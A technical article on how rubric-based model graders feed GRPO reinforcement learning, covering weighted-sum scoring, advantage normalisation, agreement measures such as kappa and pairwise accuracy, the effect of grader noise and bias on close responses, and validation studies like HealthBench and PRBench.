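# Whether model graders rank responses to the same prompt as experts do

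## How a grader's scores become a training signal

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a large language model after its initial training on text. The model, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the scoring procedure has a systematic fault, the policy tends to learn that fault.

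A short program can score responses to some tasks, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known result or running code against its tests. Medical advice, legal drafting and essay writing have no such check. Two answers to a patient's question can both be correct but differ in what they leave out or how urgently they send the patient to a doctor, and a string comparison can't identify those differences. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* links this limit to the uneven progress of language models, which have advanced quickly on tasks that a rule can check and less uniformly on the rest.

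Training produces too many responses for human experts to read. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 20,000 medical prompts with 16 responses to each, or some 320,000 responses for a single pass through the data. So developers use a grader, a model that scores responses. It may be a reward model, which learns from human choices between pairs of responses, or a general language model with instructions for grading. Reward models pick up superficial cues such as length and formatting, and a language model that rates each answer from 1 to 10 tends to favour long answers and answers it wrote itself.

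### From verdicts to a score

A rubric breaks the grader's job into smaller decisions by listing weighted requirements, usually for one prompt. Each requirement is a criterion, and the grader's decision on whether a response meets it is a verdict. Rubrics vary considerably in length. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used human-written rubrics that averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert questions in science and mathematics. Some criteria have negative weights because they describe things a response should avoid.

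The usual way to turn the verdicts into one score is a weighted sum, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives in this form:

$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. The clip turns any result below 0 into 0.

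Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-year-old's fever, and the policy writes four responses. The rest of this section uses the invented table below. It shows an expert's verdicts on five criteria, and the grader's verdict only in the two cells where the grader disagrees.

| Response | Warning signs (+4) | Dose by weight (+3) | When to see a doctor (+2) | Fluids (+1) | Recommends aspirin (−5) | Expert's score | Grader's score |
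|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | met (grader: not met) | not met | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | met | met | met | not met | not met | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | met | met | not met (grader: met) | met | not met | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| D | met | not met | met | met | not met | 0.7 | 0.7 |

All four responses are decent. The grader gives A and B the same score, which makes them a tie.

With a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a critical one, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. Under the fever rubric, a response that never mentions the warning signs but meets the other three positive criteria scores 0.6, while a response that gives only the warning signs and the advice on fluids scores 0.5. Clipping negative scores to 0 can also remove the difference between a harmful response and an empty one. A response that recommends aspirin and gets only the fluids right scores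 −0.4 before clipping and 0 after, the same as an empty response.

Sources describe clipping at different points, even for the same benchmark. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives pseudocode that clips each response's score, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) lets individual scores go negative and clips only the average over all conversations. The choice may matter little for a benchmark average, but in training it determines whether two bad responses to the same prompt can still get different scores.

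Instead of using the sum, a developer can also have the grader read the whole rubric and return a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods and found that models trained on the single rating performed better. These models did up to 31% better on HealthBench, in relative terms, than models trained on ratings given without a rubric. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control and interpret but sometimes brittle.

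Another option is to keep the sum but replace the yes/no verdicts with degrees of confidence. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion by the difference between the grader's log-probabilities for "Yes" and "No". With Mistral-7B as the grader, these continuous scores put 75.3% of the candidate groups in one labelled dataset in exactly the right order, as determined by the number of criteria each response truly satisfies. Yes/no verdicts ordered only 31.4% correctly. Counting verdicts produces many ties, and a single tie between responses that truly satisfy different numbers of criteria makes the whole group count as wrong. With continuous scores, however, a criterion on which the grader separates good from bad responses by a wide margin counts for more than its stated weight. Fan and colleagues found that correcting for this, even with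 true labels, lowered the share of correctly ordered groups to 70.3%.

### The GRPO procedure

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. To save memory and computation, GRPO drops this network and uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as the expected reward. According to *DeepSeekMath*, comparing each response with this average also suits reward models, because they learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

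One round of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the $G$ rollouts form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question; 8 and 16 are common in later work.
2. The grader scores every rollout, which gives the numbers $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation.
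5. It updates the policy, using the resulting number as the weight on each rollout.

The number that comes out of step 4 is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update gives every token of rollout $i$ the same advantage $A_i$. A positive advantage makes those tokens more probable in that context, a negative one makes them less probable, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. To keep the policy from changing too much at once, the algorithm limits how much any change in a token's probability can raise the objective, and it adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

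With the expert's scores from the table, the mean is 0.85 and the advantages of A, B, C and D are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With the grader's scores, the advantages are +0.23, +0.23, +1.15 and −1.61. Both sets of scores discourage D. But because of two wrong verdicts out of twenty, the grader's scores reinforce C most strongly, whereas the expert's scores would have discouraged it.

Implementations differ slightly, which can matter when comparing figures. The course documentation of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and tools, works through an example with eight answers, four of them correct, and gets advantages of ±0.94. Using the population standard deviation would give ±1, because it divides by $G$ instead of $G-1$. For a given group size, this choice rescales every advantage by the same factor.

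When all the scores in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, as many implementations do, to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage in such a group is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) likewise shows that when rewards only mark answers right or wrong, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong contributes no update.

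### What the update uses

Normalisation discards some information. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every score in a group, so a grader that is too generous by the same amount to every response to a prompt does no harm there. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor that multiplies every score.

Some scoring formulas that look different therefore train identically. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of the rubric score that gives credit for avoiding negative criteria and divides by the sum of all weights, positive and negative. In the fever example, the expert's scores become 1.00, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.80. For any one prompt, this version equals the unclipped weighted sum multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. After standardisation, the two formulas therefore give the same advantages unless clipping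 has changed a score.

Normalising the scores within a prompt preserves their order and relative spacing. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) correctly note in *RECURSE* that rescaling and shifting the scores leave the advantages unchanged, but their claim that optimisation relies strictly on rankings within a prompt is too strong when there are three or more rollouts. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 give advantages of +0.83, +0.58 and −1.41. Lowering the middle score to 0.2 keeps the order but changes the advantages to +1.41, −0.58 and −0.83, so the middle response is discouraged instead of reinforced. Liu and colleagues later give a better description, that the difference between two scores is the quantity that has to stay faithful.

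The advantages depend only on the order of the scores in two cases. The first is a group of two responses whose scores are standardised. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the distance between them, so the higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other −1 whatever the gap (or ±0.71 with the $G-1$ version of the standard deviation). Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note this in passing in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. The second case is any variant that replaces scores with ranks or the outcomes of comparisons before the update.

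Standardisation also discards the absolute size of the differences. A group with scores 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 yields the same advantages as a group with 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. If the 0.01 difference in the first group comes from a wrong verdict, it affects the update as much as a real difference of 0.8 would. Some versions of the algorithm, including Dr. GRPO, which Bay and Yearick describe, leave out the division by the standard deviation, so a larger gap in scores produces a larger update, even in a group of two.

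### Measures of agreement and of order

People who build graders check them against experts, using some measures that compare verdicts and others that compare the order of responses. The fever table gives a value for each.

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the expert and the grader agree. They differ on two of the twenty verdicts in the table, so raw agreement is 0.90.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement by luck:

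$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall rates of "met" but gave their verdicts independently. Each rater marks 13 of 20 criteria as met, so $p_e$ is $0.65^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.545$, and kappa is 0.78. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Macro-F1 deals with a related problem, that one kind of verdict may be much more common than the other. For each kind, "met" and "not met", the F1 score is $2a/(2a+b+c)$, where $a$ counts the verdicts of that kind on which both raters agree, $b$ counts those only the expert gave, and $c$ counts those only the grader gave. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores. In the table the F1 scores are 0.92 for "met" and 0.86 for "not met", so macro-F1 is 0.89. Medical benchmarks that follow HealthBench's protocol,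 such as *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026), report macro-F1, and *LiveMedBench* explains that plain accuracy misleads when most criteria fall on one side. On the fever table, a grader that marked every criterion "met" would have a raw agreement of 0.65, a kappa of 0 and a macro-F1 of 0.39.

Unlike these measures, pairwise accuracy compares the four responses with one another. It is the share of response pairs for one prompt that the grader puts in the same order as the expert. The expert ranks the responses A, B, C, D, from best to worst. The grader also scores A, B and C above D, but it scores C above both A and B, and ties A with B. It orders three of the six pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy is 0.50. This counts the tie as a miss, following Gunjal and colleagues, who define the measure as the fraction of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. Half credit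 for the tie would give 0.58. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, propose a version that gives a grader credit for a tie when the expert also has one.

Kendall's tau-b starts from the same pairs. Write $C$ for the number of pairs on which the two raters agree, $D$ for those that they order in opposite ways, $T_e$ for pairs that only the expert ties and $T_g$ for pairs that only the grader ties. Then

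$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_e)(C + D + T_g)}}$$

The value runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. In the table, $C$ is 3, $D$ is 2 and $T_g$ is 1, which gives 0.18. Without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives. When either rater gives all the responses the same score, tau-b is undefined, and Deutsch and colleagues point out that in practice such groups drop out of the average.

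Spearman's correlation replaces the scores with ranks and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them. The expert's ranks for A to D are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the grader's are 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 4, since tied responses share the average of their places. The result is 0.32. This is higher than tau-b here because Spearman's correlation gives extra weight to large displacements, and the grader correctly ranks D last.

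Spearman's correlation and tau-b ignore the spacing between scores, although GRPO uses it. A Pearson correlation on the raw scores within the group depends on that spacing. For the table it is 0.51, which equals the average, over the four responses, of the expert-based advantage times the grader-based one.

Measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Deutsch and colleagues distinguish a correlation computed over the scores for all items at once from one computed separately for each item and then averaged. Comparisons between graders and experts can be made either way too. Below, pooled agreement means how well grader and expert match over all prompts together. Ranking fidelity means how well the grader's ordering of the responses to one prompt matches the experts' ordering.

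On the fever table, the grader gets 90% of the verdicts and half of the pairs right. A developer would probably use this grader based on the first figure alone, but look for another based on the second. The question is which of these measures, if any, predicts before training whether a grader will teach the policy the right thing.

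## Theory: which grader errors matter within one group

A grader's score can differ from an expert's in several ways. GRPO's normalisation removes some of these differences completely and leaves others in. To separate them, write the score of response $i$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r_i = a_x + b_x q_i + c_i + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the response's quality on the expert's scale. The offset $a_x$ is the amount the grader adds to or subtracts from every response's score on this prompt. The scale $b_x$, which is positive, is the change in score for each point of quality. The bias $c_i$ comes from some other feature of the response, such as its length or style, and stays the same when the response is graded again. The noise $e_i$ changes at random each time the response is graded.

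Subtracting the group's mean gives

$$r_i - \bar r = b_x(q_i - \bar q) + (c_i - \bar c) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

The offset is gone. Dr. GRPO stops at this point and keeps the scale. Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Dividing everything by $b_x$ first, which changes nothing, shows what is left:

$$A_i = \frac{(q_i - \bar q) + \frac{1}{b_x}\left[(c_i - \bar c) + (e_i - \bar e)\right]}{\mathrm{std}\left(q + \frac{c + e}{b_x}\right)}$$

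The scale cancels if the grader has no bias or noise. Otherwise it matters, because the errors are divided by it. If a grader halves every quality difference but has the same bias and noise, those errors have twice as much influence relative to quality.

| Part of the score | After subtracting the mean | After also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | gone | gone |
| Scale | sets how much the prompt counts | sets only how much bias and noise count against quality |
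| Bias | differences between responses remain | differences remain, relative to the group's spread |
| Noise | differences between responses remain | differences remain, relative to the group's spread |

The table also helps in checking proposals for better scores. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) gave a logarithmic bonus for longer rubrics, so that a high score on a demanding prompt would produce a larger update. But all responses to a prompt share one rubric, and the paper's algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any factor that depends only on the rubric's length. The bonus can affect training only if it changes the relative spacing of the scores within a prompt.

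### Three graders

Suppose an expert scores four responses to one prompt 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86. Grader A gives every response 0.83. Grader B scores each response 0.30 lower than the expert does. Grader C starts from 0.83 for every response and adds a little random noise to each score. The table shows one possible draw of C's noise.

| Scorer | Scores | Mean absolute error | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
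| Expert | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 | | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Grader A | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.02 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Grader B | 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.30 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Grader C | 0.832, 0.829, 0.831, 0.828 | 0.02 | +1.26, −0.63, +0.63, −1.26 |

B's advantages are identical to the expert's because its only error is an offset, even though its average error is about fifteen times as large as A's or C's.

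Grader A's scores give the policy no training signal on this prompt. Ahmadi and colleagues removed prompts with fewer than four criteria from their training data, partly to avoid such groups, because short rubrics tend to produce trivial patterns of scores.

Grader C does more damage than A because its advantages are about as large as B's but are unrelated to quality. In this draw, it reinforces the worst response most and discourages the best one most. Ahmadi and colleagues want a reward to have non-zero variance whenever responses differ in quality, and C's does. A grader's scores need to vary, but variance alone doesn't show that they reflect quality.

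Pooling many prompts can make the ranking of these graders even more misleading. Suppose average quality varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, while quality within each group varies as little as in the table. A version of A that gives every response its prompt's true average would have a pooled correlation of 0.99 with the expert. If B's offset varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, its pooled correlation would be 0.56, although it would still rank the responses in every group perfectly.

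### Why close pairs are hard

Real graders fall somewhere between B and C. Take two responses whose true qualities differ by $d$, and a grader with a scale of 1, no bias, and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ on each score. The difference between the two noise terms is also Gaussian, with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. The grader orders the pair correctly unless this difference outweighs the gap, so

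$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Quality gap | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The four responses above form three pairs with a quality gap of 0.02, two with a gap of 0.04 and one with a gap of 0.06. A grader with noise of 0.05 has an expected pairwise accuracy of 0.68 on this group. On a group with qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same grader's expected accuracy is above 0.99. Because accuracy depends on these gaps, a developer who reports a grader's pairwise accuracy needs to say how far apart the responses were.

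Raising the probability for a gap of 0.02 to 0.90 requires reducing the noise to about 0.011. A developer could do this by averaging the grader's scores from about 21 separate readings of each response, provided that the errors are independent across readings.

The formula is a special case of the law of comparative judgment, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927 to explain how people compare things such as the weight of two objects or the seriousness of two crimes. In Thurstone's model, each object produces an impression that varies randomly around a fixed value, and a person prefers the object with the stronger impression at that moment. The general form allows the two impressions to have different variances and to be correlated:

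$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}}\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ matters because an error that affects both responses equally doesn't change their order. With noise of 0.05 and a gap of 0.02 between two responses, a grader orders them correctly with probability 0.74 if its errors have a correlation of 0.8, compared with 0.61 if they are uncorrelated. The offset $a_x$ is the extreme case, an error that all the responses share completely.

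Bias adds to the gap between two responses' scores or subtracts from it. If the weaker response is longer and the grader gives it an extra 0.03 for length, a true gap of 0.02 becomes −0.01, and the probability of the right order falls to 0.44. Averaging 21 readings of each response lowers that probability to 0.26, because it removes noise that sometimes offset the bias.

The harm a bias does also depends on how widely quality varies within the group. If Grader B adds 0.05 to the longest response, which is also the worst, its scores become 0.55, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, and the advantages are +0.51, −1.52, −0.17 and +1.18. The update reinforces the worst response and discourages the second-worst most. If the qualities were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the same bias would give advantages of −1.27, −0.54, +0.42 and +1.39, close to the correct values.

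### What wrong verdicts do to a rubric score

Rubric scores come from yes/no verdicts, so their noise isn't Gaussian, but the same reasoning applies. Take ten criteria of equal weight and a grader that gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently. A response that truly meets $k$ of the ten then has an expected score of

$$\frac{0.9k + 0.1(10-k)}{10} = 0.1 + 0.08k$$

Random verdict errors create an offset of 0.1 and a scale of 0.8. They also add noise with a standard deviation of 0.095, which is about the value of one criterion.

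A grader with 90% verdict accuracy ranks two responses more reliably when they differ more in how many criteria they truly meet. If one response meets eight criteria and the other seven, the grader scores the better one higher 60% of the time, ties them 24% of the time and scores the worse one higher 16% of the time. If one meets nine and the other three, the grader ranks them correctly over 99% of the time.

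The noise is larger when a rubric has fewer criteria and more unequal weights. The rubric for the fever question in the previous section has weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and −5. With the same error rate, its noise would be 0.22 before any clipping, while neighbouring responses in that example were 0.1 apart. A single grader error on the aspirin criterion shifts the score by 0.5.

Suppose all eight responses in a group truly meet eight of the ten criteria. The ideal update is zero, but because of verdict errors, the grader gives all eight the same score in only about one group in 900. In the other groups, GRPO reinforces the responses that happened to benefit from the grader's errors.

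### Restriction of range

Psychologists who study testing call this problem restriction of range. An entrance exam may predict later grades well among all applicants but poorly among admitted students, because the admitted students differ less from one another while the exam's errors stay the same size.

For a grader with a scale of 1, no bias and noise $s$, the correlation between its scores and true quality is

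$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + s^2}}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality among the responses in the sample. With noise of 0.05, the correlation is 0.97 when quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, as it may over many prompts. It is 0.41 when the standard deviation is 0.022, as in the group of four good responses.

The responses in one group come from the same policy and answer the same prompt, so their quality probably varies less than in a benchmark that mixes prompts and models. If the policy learns to give consistently good answers during training, the differences in quality shrink further, and a grader that makes the same errors as before will rank the responses less accurately. Whether the differences do shrink has to be measured.

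### How standardisation amplifies noise

Standardisation discards the absolute size of score differences, which matters most when a group's scores are close together. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, analyse this with a model that keeps only quality and noise. The reward is $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true utility and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores in a group is then approximately

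$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ gives every prompt the same total variance, no matter how much of it comes from noise. The researchers conclude that this helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

In both example groups, the noise is 0.05, so $\tau^2$ is 0.0025. The variance of quality is 0.0005 for the four similar responses and 0.05 for the four widely spread ones, so noise makes up 83% of the variance in the first group's scores and 5% in the second's. After standardisation, both groups have equal weight in training.

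If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, the close group has only about 6% of the weight of the spread one. Its ordering is still noisy, but that noise no longer has more weight than the same noise in any other group. But a reliable grader such as B would then have little effect on prompts where the true differences are small. In the experiments of Li, Zhang and colleagues, removing the division improved results with a learned reward model and made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics.

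In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about image-generation models and call the problem "illusory advantage". Their reward models often give similar images for one prompt almost the same score, so the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, is small. They factor $1/\sigma_r$ out of the gradient and conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$.

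That conclusion is too strong as it stands. It would hold if the images' distances from the group mean stayed the same while $\sigma_r$ shrank, but $\sigma_r$ is calculated from those same distances, so the two shrink together. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a paper on training models to recommend films and books, give the exact result. With the $G-1$ version of the standard deviation,

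$$\sum_i A_i^2 = G - 1$$

for every group whose scores aren't all equal, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. Groups with clustered scores don't get larger advantages than other groups. They get advantages of the usual size from differences that may mean nothing.

The small constant offers little protection at a typical grader's noise level. Li, Jiang and colleagues use 0.0001, which would let the group scored by Grader C keep about 90% of its full sum of squares, although its scores differ by no more than 0.004.

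The amplification is much weaker for scores that can only be 0 or 1. In a group of eight that contains at least one of each, the standard deviation is between 0.354 and 0.535, so dividing by it can change a group's relative weight by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of rubric scores or reward-model scores has no such lower limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues show that, in recommendation, a group in which one list includes a title recommended by one person out of 40 can get the same advantages as a group in which one list includes a title that all 40 recommended. They describe this as a worst case. One of their runs with fractional rewards diverged, but a run on a different model with controls on response length trained normally.

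#### Noise and bias over many updates

In *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of language-model agents, the researchers also split the reward into a true mean and random noise, and derive a limit on how informative an update from one prompt can be. They compare the length of the expected update with the typical size of its random error, for a version of the algorithm that subtracts the exact expected reward and doesn't standardise. The ratio is at most

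$$\sqrt{G}\,\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}}}{\sigma}$$

where $\mathrm{RV}$ is the variance of the observed rewards for the prompt and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

However, the observed variance includes the noise, so $\sqrt{\mathrm{RV}}$ can't be smaller than $\sigma$ and the limit can't fall below $\sqrt{G}$. The same steps give a tighter limit with the variance of true quality in place of $\mathrm{RV}$, because the noise averages to zero and only the true part of the reward contributes to the expected update. For groups of four with noise of 0.05, this limit is 0.9 if quality varies as little as in the close group and 8.9 if it varies as much as in the spread one. In the close case, the random part of the update from one prompt is larger than the useful part.

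The difference matters for methods that select prompts by their score variance. *RAGEN-2* kept the groups with the most reward variance and raised peak success on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from 0.17 to 0.38. The puzzle's rules determine the rewards, so the variance reflects real differences between attempts. With a noisy grader, the same filter could select groups whose scores vary because of the noise.

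Noise does less harm if it is independent between prompts, because its pushes on the policy then point in different directions and partly cancel. *RAGEN-2* shows that under updates of pure noise, the expected squared distance between the parameters and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. If every step instead pushes in the same direction, the distance itself grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 1,000 steps of equal size, consistent pushes have moved the parameters about 32 times as far as random ones.

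A bias towards long answers or a particular style favours the same feature on prompt after prompt. This fits the failures that Wang and colleagues report in image training, where one reward model led to oversaturated images and another to an unnaturally dark style. Random noise alone wouldn't produce a consistent style, so it's more likely that the quality differences had become small and a consistent bias in the reward model made up much of the standardised score.

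Wang and colleagues propose replacing each image's score with its win rate, the share of its comparisons with other images in the group that it wins. They expect this to help because win rates have a larger variance than scores, because relative judgments are less sensitive to the reward model's flaws, and because people also judge images by comparison. The larger variance can't help by itself, since GRPO still divides by the standard deviation. If a model that always picks a winner compares eight equally good images in pairs, the 28 wins can't divide evenly among them, so the win rates must differ and GRPO will reinforce some images over others. If win rates train better models, as they did in the researchers' own experiments, it is probably because the comparisons order close pairs more accurately than separate scores do.

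#### Evidence for keeping the division

The theory doesn't show that developers should always remove the division by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, standard GRPO reached 76% correct format and GRPO without the division reached 0%, though their average accuracy on the tool calls was nearly the same. This setting adds several rewards together, and the signal-plus-noise model doesn't cover the balance between them.

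There is also evidence that the division does harm. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained agents on long tasks where success is rare and added a very small reward for intermediate steps. When every attempt in a group fails, only the small reward varies, and standardisation raises it to full weight. The paper compared runs with and without the division and found that the division alone made the difference between catastrophic and benign results.

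### Where the assumptions fail

The calculations above assume that a grader's errors are independent and that each response has one true quality. Neither is quite true in practice.

Errors on different criteria of one response can have a common cause. For example, a confident tone might make the grader more willing to mark several criteria as met. With ten equal criteria and 10% errors, a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of verdicts would raise the noise in the score from 0.095 to 0.13. Adding more criteria would then help less than it would if the errors were independent.

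Errors on different responses can also be related, and their effect depends on whether the whole group shares them. If the grader misreads a criterion in the same way for every response, subtracting the group mean removes the mistake. But rollouts from one policy often share phrases or arguments, and a grader may misjudge a certain phrase every time it sees it. If half the group uses that phrase, the mistake biases the comparison between those responses and the others. The grader will probably repeat the mistake on a second reading, so averaging repeated readings removes less error than the calculation of 21 readings implies.

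The offset and scale can also vary among responses to the same prompt. For example, a grader may have no criterion that separates a good answer from an excellent one. The scale is then close to zero for the best responses and normal for the rest.

The assumption of a single quality scale is harder to fix. One answer to a medical question can be safer and another more complete, and two competent doctors may prefer different ones. If experts do share a scale but their judgments are noisy, the same formula applies to them. Two experts with noise of 0.05 would agree on the order of a pair with a gap of 0.02 only 52% of the time. A perfect grader would agree with each of them 61% of the time, which is an example of an expert ceiling, the highest agreement with expert judgments that any grader could reach.

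If experts have different standards, averaging over more of them doesn't bring the result closer to one true order. In the main dataset used by Li, Jiang and colleagues, a Reddit user who asks for film recommendations gets replies from 5.3 people on average, and 88% of the recommended titles come from only one person. An earlier training method scored all the lists in a group against the reply of one person chosen at random. The reward had a standard deviation of 0.175 across people and 0.022 across lists, and the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. The researchers consider the disagreement legitimate, but it acted as noise for the policy. They instead score each list against the combined titles from all the replies, which in effect decides what quality should mean for that prompt.

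The decomposition also assumes that each score depends on only one response. This fails when a grader reads the whole group at once or when the reward is a win rate. Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the mean then changes the objective rather than only reducing variance. GRPO rewards each response for beating the others, even if it does so by lowering their scores. Win rates within a group always have the same total, so no change in the policy can raise the group's average reward. The update still pushes the policy towards responses that win, but the average reward can't be used to tell whether the responses are getting better.

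## Studies that pool agreement over many prompts

The usual evidence for a rubric grader is a study of its pooled agreement with experts, verdict by verdict.

### The validation studies

HealthBench's developers validated their grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in this way and found that its verdicts agreed with physicians' more closely than physicians agreed with one another. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) reproduced that result on 3,000 randomly chosen examples that physicians had graded. They then used GPT-4.1 to check Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 physician-written criteria. Their own coders had no clinical expertise, so the accuracy results depend on the grader.

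Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) compared three candidate graders for *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks. For 101 of the tasks, two experts and each candidate marked every criterion on two responses, one from GPT-5 and one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers pooled all the verdicts and found that o4-mini and GPT-4.1 matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other. The researchers chose o4-mini because it cost less.

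Two papers on training also checked their graders against people. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* collected about 3,200 expert verdicts in medicine and as many in science, on responses by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 100 solutions to mathematics problems from different stages of training and compared their grader's verdicts on 664 rubric items with those of two of the paper's authors.

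| Study | Grader | Match with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | macro-F1 0.707 | macro-F1 0.681 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | o4-mini | kappa 0.603, macro-F1 0.801 | kappa 0.589, macro-F1 0.813 |
| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | GPT-OSS-120B | macro-F1 0.802 (medicine), 0.801 (science) | none given |
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 89.3% raw agreement, kappa 0.76 | none given |

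The figures in different rows aren't comparable because the criteria differ in difficulty. For example, checking whether a response "multiplies the two equations" is easier than judging whether a doctor's advice was suitably cautious. In the PRBench row, o4-mini scores slightly higher than a second expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, which suggests the two are about equal.

These studies can establish that a grader reads criteria much as an expert does. They include criteria that responses clearly meet, criteria that responses clearly miss and, in PRBench and HealthBench, criteria that describe mistakes. The medical and science check in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers only criteria with positive weights, so it doesn't test whether a grader recognises harmful content that a rubric penalises.

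Papers also report agreement about the rubric itself. In PRBench, independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed HealthBench criteria into 29 general principles, and two experts who checked 500 of the groupings had a kappa of 0.9. These figures support the content of the rubrics, but a grader could still apply a well-written criterion badly.

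### From verdicts to the order of responses

A simple model shows roughly what the HealthBench figures imply for ranking. Suppose each criterion has a right answer, "met" and "not met" are equally common, and physicians and the grader err independently, each as likely to mistake "met" for "not met" as the reverse. Macro-F1 then equals raw agreement. Two physicians who are each wrong on 20% of verdicts would agree 68% of the time, the observed figure. A grader that agrees with such physicians 70.7% of the time would be wrong on about 15.5% of verdicts.

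So under these assumptions GPT-4.1 is more accurate than one physician. The expert ceiling, which a perfect grader would reach, is only 0.80.

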